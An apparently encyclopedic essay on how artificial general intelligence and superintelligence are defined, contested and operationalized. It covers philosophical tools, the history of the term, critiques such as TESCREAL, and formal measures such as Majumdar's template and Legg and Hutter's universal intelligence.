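# How artificial general intelligence and superintelligence are defined and used

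## The terms and the tools for analysing them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of cognitive tasks, unlike a program that can only play chess. Superintelligence is an intellect that would far outperform people in virtually every domain. Several AI companies say they aim to build AGI or superintelligence. Both terms also appear in contracts, forecasts and arguments about risk, but the people who use them disagree about what would count as either.

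On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra fitted the definition. Days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* collected some replies. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested Astra on its own benchmark, saw meaningful progress but said it was not claiming AGI. Walsh's prediction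 is a factual one that anyone with access to the model can check. But finding such failures would not end the argument, because Brockman could accept all of them and still say that Astra is AGI.

### AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence

"Human-level AI" describes how well a system performs without specifying how many things it can do, but many writers use it as a synonym for AGI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, separates performance from generality. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google considers the first large language models, which learned to predict the next word of a text, barely articulate but general. He and Peter Norvig therefore argued in 2023 that AGI was already here. In these terms, AGI is a general system at roughly the human level, and superintelligence is a general system far above it. Ben Goertzel, an early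 advocate of AGI, always expected AGI to become superintelligence because he regards the human level as an arbitrary point.

The distinction between AGI and superintelligence becomes less clear when we consider which humans a system is compared with. A system that equals the median adult at everything is much weaker than one that equals the best specialist in every field. Nobody is the best at everything, so the stronger system would surpass any individual person, which is close to what many people mean by superintelligence.

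The abilities of AI systems are also jagged, meaning that they are far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. A jagged system therefore has no single date on which it reaches human level. Judging it by its average ability gives an earlier date for AGI than waiting for its weakest ability to catch up, by which time most of its other abilities will be superhuman. The definition in OpenAI's charter covers autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work", which allows some weaknesses but requires better than human performance elsewhere. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, or something else, such as consciousness or a soul.

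### Describing and praising at once

AGI is hard to define partly because of the word "intelligence". *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of how people argue about AGI, classes it as a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone courageous, for example, means saying that they faced danger for a worthwhile end and approving of it. Calling a system intelligent likewise describes what it does and rates it. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected on these grounds to the phrase "economically valuable" in OpenAI's charter. She told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, institutions and what societies choose to reward, and that the phrase ranks productivity above care or ethical judgement. A system that did most office work well but handled moral decisions badly could pass the charter's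 test, and whether it should be called AGI depends partly on what one thinks intelligence is for.

Some researchers concede the point about their own terms. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) proposes the label "True Intelligence" and admits that the label takes a position in a contested debate, but holds that the five architectural conditions behind it are non-evaluative. This seems only partly right, because whether a system meets a given condition can be a matter of fact, but choosing those five conditions over others is a judgement about what matters.

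Thick concepts lead to a particular kind of dispute, which the philosopher W. B. Gallie described in his lecture *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956). He argued that competent users of some concepts will endlessly dispute their proper use, with respectable arguments on every side. He imagined a bowling championship with no points and no judges. One team specialises in speed, another in direction, another in swerve, and each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they sincerely think it plays the game best. No general principle can settle the dispute, but a fine performance can still give a wavering supporter of another team a good reason to change sides.

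Gallie set seven conditions for such a concept, and AGI meets most of them.

1. *The term credits someone with a valued achievement.* This mostly holds. People who expect AGI to end in disaster use the word too, but they generally grant that building it would be a feat.
2. *The achievement is internally complex, though people value it as a whole.* AGI bundles many abilities under one name.
3. *People can rank its parts differently without absurdity.* Brockman stressed Astra's skill at operating a computer. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, wants a system that learns well from far less reading, and Goertzel misses a creative spark.
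4. *It is open: changing circumstances can alter what counts, in ways nobody can lay down in advance.* As Musser recalls, the field used to redraw the line between machine and human after each success, such as those in chess and Go.
5. *Each party knows that others contest its use, and has some feel for their criteria.* Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" in the same briefing in which he welcomed reporters to the AGI era, according to a report that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.
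6. *All users trace the concept to an original exemplar whose authority they acknowledge.* This is the doubtful one.
7. *Competition between the rival uses plausibly keeps the exemplar's achievement alive and develops it as well as possible.* This inherits the doubt about the exemplar. Rival definitions of AGI have produced a variety of tests, but Gallie himself warned that such competition can cost more than it yields.

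The first five conditions define an essentially contested concept. Gallie added the last two to distinguish it from a confused one, where people use one word for two concepts and have no real disagreement. *When I say … essentially contested concept* (Bowker, 2026) describes an exemplar as "a common ancestor each claims to represent truly". For democracy, Gallie pointed to a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, in which many movements drew inspiration from the French Revolution.

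Human intelligence is the obvious candidate for AGI's exemplar, since nearly every definition uses it as a reference point, but it fits Gallie's condition awkwardly. His exemplar is something people did and others try to carry on, whereas nobody achieved the human mind, and the parties disagree about which humans set the standard. Pennanen's (2021) dissertation, also titled *Essentially Contested Concepts*, separates a narrow reading of the condition, which requires a single exemplar, from a broad one, which accepts a tradition of argument. AGI probably fails the narrow reading, because the people who first pursued it had no AGI to imitate. The long effort to build thinking machines might satisfy the broad reading.

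Many philosophers would drop the condition. According to Pennanen, Ernest Gellner objected that how a concept works now does not depend on its origins, and John Gray denied that disputants always share an exemplar. Simon Evnine is unusual in treating the condition as central. Alasdair MacIntyre's objection is the closest to the AGI case. In much of social inquiry, he held, people are still arguing about which instances are the standard ones, and the same is true of the people arguing over Astra.

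The distinction matters because a confused term needs a different remedy from a contested one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies Gallie's account to AGI but leaves the exemplar question open, relying only on the prediction that more evidence about capabilities will not by itself settle the dispute. But it also compares three leading ways of measuring AGI and concludes: "These are not three estimates of one quantity. They are three quantities." If that is correct, giving each quantity its own name would resolve much of the disagreement, leaving a dispute over who gets to keep the name "AGI".

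Gallie observed that people keep disputing what "art" and "democracy" mean even after someone has laid out all the different uses. Brockman still wants to use the term AGI, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term", and no one arguing over the meaning of democracy dismisses that word in the same way. AGI seems to be a partly contested concept that is also quite ambiguous. In any dispute about it, it helps to spell out both meanings first, to see whether the two sides still disagree.

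### From a concept to a score

To judge whether a machine is intelligent, researchers have to operationalize intelligence, that is, replace the concept with a procedure that yields a score or a yes-or-no answer. Alan Turing did this when he replaced the question of whether machines can think with the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Anyone can run such a procedure, but it may leave out part of the original concept. The psychologist Edwin Boring raised this worry about human intelligence tests in 1923. According to *Unsocial Intelligence*, he objected not only that checking one intelligence test against another was circular, but also that testers had set aside most of what people mean by intelligence and kept the part they could measure.

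Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the procedure used to assess it. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He compared it with six families of positions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under three other families: those that rank systems by capability level, those that borrow the structure of human ability tests, and those that measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Economic definitions gave no result because evidence that AI was replacing labour was lacking, and the sixth position rules out yes-or-no answers on principle. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and newer models might well change some of the results. The disagreement between the families does not depend on the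 date of the evidence, because they measure different things.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. A test can fall short by covering only part of the concept, or by rewarding something else, such as having seen the questions before. Brockman cited Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark, and declared it saturated. Walsh replied that the benchmark measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, which are one part of general intelligence. Johnson went further and told Information Age that no definition or measurement construct is stable enough to judge the claim against. Her argument is a better reason to withhold a verdict than to conclude, as she did, that Astra has not achieved AGI, because denying that a system is AGI requires a stable construct just as much as affirming it does.

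### Shared words and promised futures

Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the term "boundary object" in 1989 for things that let groups cooperate without agreeing. *Towards Reference Architectures for Trustworthy Collaborative Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) quotes a definition of such an object as "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" yet robust enough to keep a common identity from place to place. The term AGI has worked this way. Researchers treat AGI as a scientific problem, investors treat it as a prospect, and OpenAI and Microsoft for some years used it as a trigger in their contract. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) notes that Star later objected to people applying her term to anything with a little interpretive flexibility. Calling AGI a boundary object therefore requires showing that groups use the term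 to coordinate, as the two companies did, and not only that it means several things.

Cooperation of this kind can go wrong without anyone noticing. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) calls a word a "counterfeit boundary object" when each side wrongly believes the other understands it the same way. The paper is about psychological vocabulary in AI governance, but "AGI" can also be a genuine or counterfeit boundary object, depending on the audience. The reporters who heard Brockman call AGI fuzzy knew that the word was loose, but a reader who sees only the headline and thinks AGI involves consciousness takes away a different claim and has no way of knowing it is different.

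Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim defined sociotechnical imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect to reach through science and technology. They first used the idea to compare nations. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) extends it to firms through two essays from late 2024, one by Altman and one by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Both men deny being prophets while making prophecies, and both present AGI's arrival as the next step in human history. The essays are good evidence that executives perform such a vision in public but poor evidence that anyone else holds it, and Barkett grants that close reading cannot show how audiences respond.

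The sociology of expectations studies the effects of particular promises. Harro van Lente, and later Mads Borup and colleagues, studied how the promise of a technology attracts money, talent and legitimacy, which then make the promise more likely to come true. This is a form of performativity, in which a statement helps bring about what it describes. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips, and nobody pays for a training run of that size without expecting something from it. But a promise with no workable method behind it ends in a bust, and AI has a long history of booms and busts. Announcing that AGI has arrived also doesn't make a model more capable, though it may well change what people are willing to call AGI.

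### Socially shaped does not mean unreal

All of these tools treat AGI as a socially shaped concept, whose content and use depend partly on the interests, institutions and values of the people who use it. Describing a concept this way does not imply that the thing itself does not exist, though readers often take it to. In *The Social Construction of What?*, the philosopher Ian Hacking (1999) asked what people are claiming when they call something a social construction. They start from some X that everyone takes for granted, and hold that X need not have existed or need not be as it is. Very often they add that X is bad and that we would be better off without it. *The Social Construction of Social Construction* (2023), a set of reading notes on the book, lists these as separate theses, and a person can accept the first without the others. Hacking also pointed out that X is usually the idea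 of a thing and not the thing itself.

Three claims about AGI are distinct: that the idea has a social history, that it refers to nothing real, and that we should drop it. The first is true, as it is of every technical term, but it does not imply the second. When astronomers voted on a definition of "planet" in 2006, they changed Pluto's classification but not its orbit. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra would have that ability even if nobody had coined the term AGI.

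First Things' review, also titled *The Social Construction of What?*, draws from Hacking the lesson that a socially constructed X is only an idea that expresses a social attitude, not a hard reality. That may be true of the idea of AGI, but it doesn't change the machines. Some constructionists would also dispute that socially constructed things aren't real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction* describe accounts on which categories such as race and gender are real and arise from social practice. A working system can also have a thoroughly social history, as when a promise attracts the money used to fulfil it.

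The third claim needs its own evidence about whom the idea misleads and what it helps people do. Officials argue over where to draw a poverty line, but a country may still be better off with one. A person can also criticise the term "AGI" without doubting that the technology is possible. Altman called AGI an irrelevant marketing term in the same interview in which he said it was "sort of" here, or at least close.

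Social history is relevant to how far to trust a particular speaker. Aguilera Briones compares a definition of AGI from a company that profits from the verdict to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which may be sound but is not independent. OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, which is a reason to want a second opinion on Huang's announcement, but not a reason to think Astra is less capable.

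## How AGI became a research goal

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud warned that AGI and tiny machines that build things molecule by molecule could restart the arms race. A country with fully automated arms factories could multiply its arsenal very quickly. Rivals of roughly equal strength would each want to start building first, and in a crisis each would gain by striking first. By advanced AGI, Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do the work of a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". He wanted arms control and a shared international security system, not a programme to build AGI, and his use of the term attracted no followers.

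The people who built a community around the term had never heard of Gubrud's paper. *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel's account, says that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which implied that most AI researchers were working on something else, and Goertzel decided it was too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence".

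The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same thing. Goertzel and Pennachin disliked that term because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an insult to the builders of systems like the chess computer Deep Blue, and because the philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. "AGI" still expressed a protest against narrow AI, but more politely, and it left out the question of minds. It also recalled the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel admits that all three words are flawed, and that no real system will ever be totally general.

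### From a conference to companies

Springer published the book in the mid-2000s, and an annual AGI conference followed from 2008. It gave researchers who wanted to build general systems somewhere to present work that drew little interest at mainstream AI conferences. At the 2010 meeting, for example, Goertzel offered a formal definition that separated how general an intelligence is from how capable it is. The conferences brought little money, and prestige only among people who were already convinced. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and critic of the AGI goal, recalls in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that people with such views were on the fringe in the early 2010s, and that many in the field laughed at Elon Musk's warnings about AI.

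In August 2010, Demis Hassabis gave a talk in San Francisco about approaches to building AGI. According to a profile carried by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, he hesitated before saying the term. That year he founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman and Legg, who had suggested the term eight years earlier. The philosopher Émile Torres told Justin Hendrix, in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), that Hassabis and Legg already belonged to circles that expected superintelligence to be the turning point of human history. Torres also credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, with helping DeepMind get started and find funding. Google bought the company in 2014.

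A company can recruit people who don't share its founders' goal more easily than a conference on AGI can. Once companies were pursuing AGI, people could therefore work towards it without believing in it. Torres, for example, knows people at DeepMind who work on specific problems and are critical of the founders' worldview.

OpenAI followed in December 2015, with a pledge of $1 billion from its backers. Its founding announcement referred to human-level AI. Its 2018 charter made AGI the explicit target, but its definition narrowed the goal to economically valuable work. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* traces Altman's decision to found the company to the "doomer" canon, the writings that warn of an AI catastrophe, and Torres notes that Altman has openly credited Yudkowsky's influence.

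### The north-star critique

By 2025, AGI had moved from the fringe to the centre of AI research. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that this was a mistake. It describes six "traps" that stop researchers from choosing good goals, and says that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

People fall into the *illusion of consensus* when they share a word and assume that they share a goal. Much media coverage repeats companies' claims about AGI as though everyone knew what the word meant. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't object to contested terms in themselves. Researchers on privacy and fairness know that people disagree about what those words mean, and they debate it openly.

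A vague goal also *supercharges bad science*, because almost any result can pass for progress towards it. One team found that its model could link objects to a wider visual context and presented this as evidence of "imagination", a word that implies far more than the experiment tested. Researchers also tend to find a pattern while exploring their data and then report it as though they had set out to test for it. This is harder to catch when nobody has said what result would count against the claim.

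*Presuming value-neutrality* means treating a choice about values as purely technical. An example is "universal intelligence", which Legg and Marcus Hutter defined with a mathematical formula. Any definition of intelligence favours some abilities over others, including this one, although the formula looks neutral.

In a *goal lottery*, a research goal succeeds through luck or incentives instead of merit. The name comes from Sara Hooker's "hardware lottery", her argument that deep learning succeeded partly because chips that suited it happened to be available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count OpenAI's economic definition of AGI as an example, along with the race for top scores on popular benchmarks, which brings researchers money and reputation even when the scores are weak evidence of performance in real use.

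Developers take on *generality debt* when they rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. It resembles "technical debt", the programmers' term for a shortcut that someone will have to fix later. The paper lists eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, from handling many tasks to coping with data unlike anything seen in training. A supposedly holistic benchmark is usually a collection of specific tasks, which may not be the ones users need.

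Lastly, *normalized exclusion* is the habit of leaving out the people and disciplines that a technology affects. Image-recognition software from large companies labelled Black people as gorillas, and the problem persisted more than eight years after its discovery. Few researchers outside those companies can afford the computing power to pursue AGI, so outsiders have little say over the goal.

The gorilla example is weak evidence for the argument because the software was narrow AI and the problem came to light in 2015, before most of these companies talked about AGI. Much of the paper's evidence similarly documents real faults in AI research without showing that talk of AGI made them worse. The argument is more convincing for the illusion of consensus and generality debt, where the vagueness of the term "AGI" is itself the fault.

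Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their scientific, engineering and social goals precisely, and pursue many goals instead of one. Funders could, for instance, spread computing power more evenly across different approaches. The group also wants users, data annotators, people from other disciplines and the people affected to help set the goals.

They consider keeping AGI as a goal and defining it better, and concede that some researchers have avoided some of the traps this way. But they argue that people want AGI precisely because it offers the field a single vision, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the word now carries too much hype for any definition to fix. If the field must have one goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". This seems at least as exposed to the illusion of consensus as AGI is, since nearly everyone can agree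 to it and mean different things.

### Can a vague goal coordinate research?

One reply to the critique is that a goal can be useful without a precise definition. People can use the goal "build something general" to decide whom to work with, which results to follow up and which profitable distractions to ignore. In 2010 nobody knew how to build a general system, so a precise target would have had to include guesses about the method that might have been wrong.

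The history of language models gives this reply some support. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that less than a decade ago, training one took only a handful of graphics chips, so a university lab could in principle have made the breakthrough behind GPT. Money alone can't explain why OpenAI was the one to make it, in 2018. A company looking for generality had a reason to keep enlarging a program that predicted the next word, even before the program was very useful.

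The effort to build general AI succeeded. The writer Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that earlier landmarks such as the Go program AlphaGo were each trained for a particular purpose, while language models turned out to be general. Sloan concluded in January 2026 that AGI had arrived. Whether or not one calls it AGI, a system like Astra is general in a way that no system was in 2010, so it is hard to argue that the goal was too vague to work towards.

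But the history of AI research also supports having many goals. University researchers developed backpropagation and reinforcement learning, two of the basic methods for training AI. Google researchers working on machine translation developed the network design that GPT uses. DeepMind built AlphaFold for a specific task, predicting the shapes of proteins. The goal of AGI seems to have helped more with coordinating hiring and investment than with identifying which methods would work.

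Some of the critique's warnings about traps have also held up well. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubted that even the ARC benchmarks, whose designers wanted to counter narrow score-chasing, would escape it. Brockman's appeal to Astra's score on the latest ARC benchmark suggests that this doubt was justified. Other researchers have tried to make the goal more precise without giving it up, which is roughly the compromise that the critique rejected. Fortune (2026) describes one such framework, from a team led by Dan Hendrycks, which divides general intelligence into ten cognitive domains and on which GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%.

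Blili-Hamelin and colleagues asked whether AGI was the best goal to pursue. They never predicted that the pursuit would fail, so its success doesn't refute them. Answering their question would require knowing what researchers would have built if funders had spread the same computing power across other goals.

### The community around AI safety

Two papers in an April 2024 special issue of the journal *First Monday* discuss the beliefs of people involved with AGI. The first, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* by Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, is about people who want to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe. Many of them are effective altruists, who use evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good, or longtermists, who hold that our effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

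Ahmed and colleagues argue that these overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four places where this happens: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. As an illustration, they describe an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the forums. The community thus supplies staff to companies whose products its members worry about.

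It grew with the help of money from donors such as the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, who funded many of its projects in 2022 through his FTX Future Fund. The fund dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt. Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors used such grants to buy time off from teaching and never looked into the ideas behind the funding. Some forum users advised one another not to mention a project's links to effective altruism.

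This is good evidence that a close-knit community exists and has influence, but it doesn't show that the community is wrong about AI. Every scientific field has shared values, jargon and trusted insiders. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) infers from the study that there is a risk of "monoculture", in which a group that relies on trust and reputation stops hearing outside criticism. That risk is real but not confined to AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed more than 6,000 papers and found that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly stay within their own field, so the ethicists are insular too.

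Associating AI safety with AGI has affected what counts as safety work. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that some researchers and organisations implicitly equate the field with worries about AGI, and so treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the field has responded to such criticism by taking in more work on governance and on the safety of whole systems. Ahmed's 2024 criticism that the catastrophic risks are fully speculative is harder to make now that OpenAI has rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity.

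### The TESCREAL thesis

The second paper, by Gebru and Torres, is far more hostile. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024) they argue that a family of seven ideologies drives the race to build AGI, and that the family descends from eugenics. The acronym stands for:

- **Transhumanism**, the view that people should use technology to enhance themselves radically.
- **Extropianism**, the first organised transhumanist movement, from the early 1990s.
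- **Singularitarianism**, which expects AI to improve itself rapidly until it far surpasses us.
- **Cosmism**, which adds the settlement of space and the re-engineering of the universe. Goertzel wrote a manifesto for its modern form.
- **Rationalism**, here meaning a community that Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better.
- **Effective altruism** and **longtermism**, as described above.

Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, says that Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, journalists' reports on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics. The historical link to eugenics is transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists developed. Globaia, which has published an outline of the paper, dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957 and the movement to the late 1980s. Gebru and Torres also point to people who belong to several of the groups, a shared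 belief that AI will bring either utopia or doom, and the billions of dollars that wealthy sympathisers have given. Gebru told Truthdig that reading Goertzel had shown her a direct link, because in her account he wants AGI in order to create "post-humans".

Gebru and Torres also object to AGI on practical grounds. They argue that engineers can test a product only against a defined use, so nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything. Someone who rejects everything they say about eugenics could still accept this argument. It does not rule out useful tests of particular abilities.

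Critics of AI safety still rely on the thesis. *Whose Safety?* (2026), for example, uses it to argue that the field's ties to eugenics make it harder to address anti-Blackness in AI.

Ozy Brennan's detailed reply, *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, begins by granting that the label has a use. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that AI will shape the whole future and that intelligences descended from humanity could spread to the stars. An outsider may well miss these shared assumptions. However, people can hold them without having the same ideology. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI but have no interest in becoming post-human. Brennan argues that Torres too often treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as holding all of them.

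Gebru and Torres's argument is open to the charge of guilt by association. An idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true or harmful now. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical idea of correlation, and nobody rejects correlation for that reason. Gebru and Torres partly answer this by arguing that the old attitudes are still present. They quote offensive remarks by leading figures and note support for the work of Charles Murray, whom they regard as a scientific racist. The remarks are fair evidence against the people who made them, but much weaker evidence about the thousands of others working on AGI. Gebru and Torres accept that many of these people reject the ideologies or don't know about them.

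Torres also told Hendrix that without these ideologies we would almost certainly not be talking about AGI. This is plausible as an explanation of why DeepMind and OpenAI began, which the profit motive doesn't explain, since there was little profit in AGI in 2010. But it is too strong a claim about the goal itself, which is older. Briefly's *The Man Who Invented AGI* describes the 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College where John McCarthy and others discussed how to make machines think like humans, decades before there was an organised transhumanist movement. The ideologies probably had more effect on who pursued general AI, and when, than on whether anyone would.

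Brennan's last major objection is to Torres's fear that people who dream of a vast future will sacrifice the living to reach it. Brennan finds that the actions Torres complains of are mostly ordinary, such as raising funds and advising governments. Bankman-Fried's fraud is the obvious exception, though effective altruists condemned it. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who thinks AI might cause human extinction within 30 years has reason to make it a priority without caring about settling the stars, while a longtermist who thinks it won't can work on something else.

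## What a definition of AGI is made of

Legg and Goertzel described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Legg later worked with a team at Google DeepMind that found this too vague. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, object that it leaves open which tasks and which people. Anyone who wants a definition that gives verdicts has to make at least eight choices:

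1. *Tasks.* These could be all the problems a computer can represent, everything people do, or only what employers pay for.
2. *Weights.* Failing at one task in twenty matters more if the failures include remembering what happened yesterday.
3. *Reference class.* The people in the comparison could be median adults, graduates, professionals or the best in the world.
4. *Threshold.* The system might have to match those people on most tasks or on all of them.
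5. *Autonomy.* Some definitions require the system to work alone, while others let a person direct it.
6. *Cost and time.* Most systems do better with more computing power, more attempts and more tools.
7. *Physical tasks.* Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested sending a machine into an unfamiliar house to make coffee. Many definitions of AGI require nothing of the kind.
8. *Performance or learning.* The system might need to have the skills already, or only to pick them up quickly.

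### A template with blanks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, provides a notation with room for most of these choices. Majumdar holds that the sentence "A is AGI" has no definite meaning by itself, and replaces it with

$$\text{AGI}(A \mid \mathcal{T}, \mu, \Pi, B)$$

Here $A$ is the system, and the other four symbols are blanks for the speaker to fill in:

- $\mathcal{T}$ is the family of tasks that count.
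- $\mu$ is a probability distribution over those tasks. It works as a set of weights, since a task that comes up more often matters more.
- $\Pi$ is the rule for scoring each task.
- $B$ is the budget, which limits computing power, memory, practice, time and the use of tools.

The system then has to meet nine requirements. The closest to most people's idea of AGI is breadth:

$$\Pr_{\tau \sim \mu}\big(\Pi(\tau, A; B) \ge \theta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

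In words, the system must have a probability of at least $1-\delta$ of scoring $\theta$ or better on a task $\tau$ drawn at random from the mix $\mu$. With $\theta = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.05$, for example, it must score at least 70% on at least 95% of the tasks, weighted by $\mu$. The other eight requirements are adapting to a task with limited practice, carrying experience over to new tasks, combining skills, coping with small disturbances, pursuing high-level goals, benefiting from tools, judging its own chances of success, and keeping to constraints such as safety rules.

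Some of these are odd conditions for AGI. One requires tools to raise the system's average score by a fixed amount, so a system that already got full marks without tools wouldn't qualify. The four blanks are more useful than the nine requirements, and anyone can keep them while choosing a different test.

The template has no blank for a human reference class. Majumdar dismisses "human-level" as a "sociological comparison", because people vary so much and each is good mainly at what their surroundings prepared them for. But most people who had to choose a value for $\theta$ would probably start with how well humans do.

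Majumdar proves that a system can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof takes one task the system does well and one it does badly, and puts all the weight on each in turn. The proof is correct, but a similar argument would show that nobody is a good driver in any absolute sense, since everyone drives badly on an icy enough road. We can still talk about good drivers because we have roughly the same roads in mind, but it is much less clear that people who argue about AGI have the same tasks in mind.

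The paper also states that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can overturn a verdict of AGI, which is more than its theorem establishes. Suppose a definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks and a system fails on 3%. At least two percentage points of the weight would have to shift onto tasks the system fails before it stopped qualifying. Small changes can therefore overturn the verdict only for systems near the threshold. A companion theorem about robustness has a similar problem, because its proof works only if the definition tolerates no failures.

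### What the undecidability result shows

Majumdar claims that AGI is undecidable. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, published in 1953, which covers any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, such as printing the number 7 at some point. Rice proved that no program can read the code of any given program and always determine correctly whether that program has the property. Whether a system is AGI depends on what it does, so Majumdar concludes that no program can read any given system's code and always determine correctly whether the system is AGI, and that a system cannot reliably determine this about itself.

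The proof doesn't show that AGI is impossible. It assumes that at least one possible system is AGI, because Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a property that every program lacks.

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but programmers often prove things about individual programs. People can also test a system without reading its code. A tester who draws 1,000 tasks at random from $\mu$ can usually estimate the failure rate to within about three percentage points. This estimate isn't certain, but few people require certainty to call a surgeon competent either.

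The proof also has a gap. Rice's theorem covers programs that might run forever, whereas Majumdar's systems have limited resources. If the list of tasks is finite and each has a time limit, a tester could in principle run the system on every task, stop it at the time limit, and count the failures. The question would then be decidable, though the test might require far too much computation.

Majumdar infers that it makes no sense to plan for an AI that repeatedly improves itself and certifies each successor as AGI. But such an AI could instead check that its successor scores better on a large set of tasks, which Majumdar accepts is possible.

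### Two formal measures of intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that could apply to people, dogs, chess programs and anything else that acts. IQ scores wouldn't do, because they only rank people against other people. Legg and Hutter started from an informal definition, on which intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

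$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, which receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess, that responds to those actions. (Majumdar uses the same letter for the mix of tasks.)
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
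- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit environment about one in a million.
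- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the weighted sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter couldn't weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They gave simpler environments more weight to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will normally predict 10. A complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next one, but a person who answered 58 would do badly on an intelligence test.

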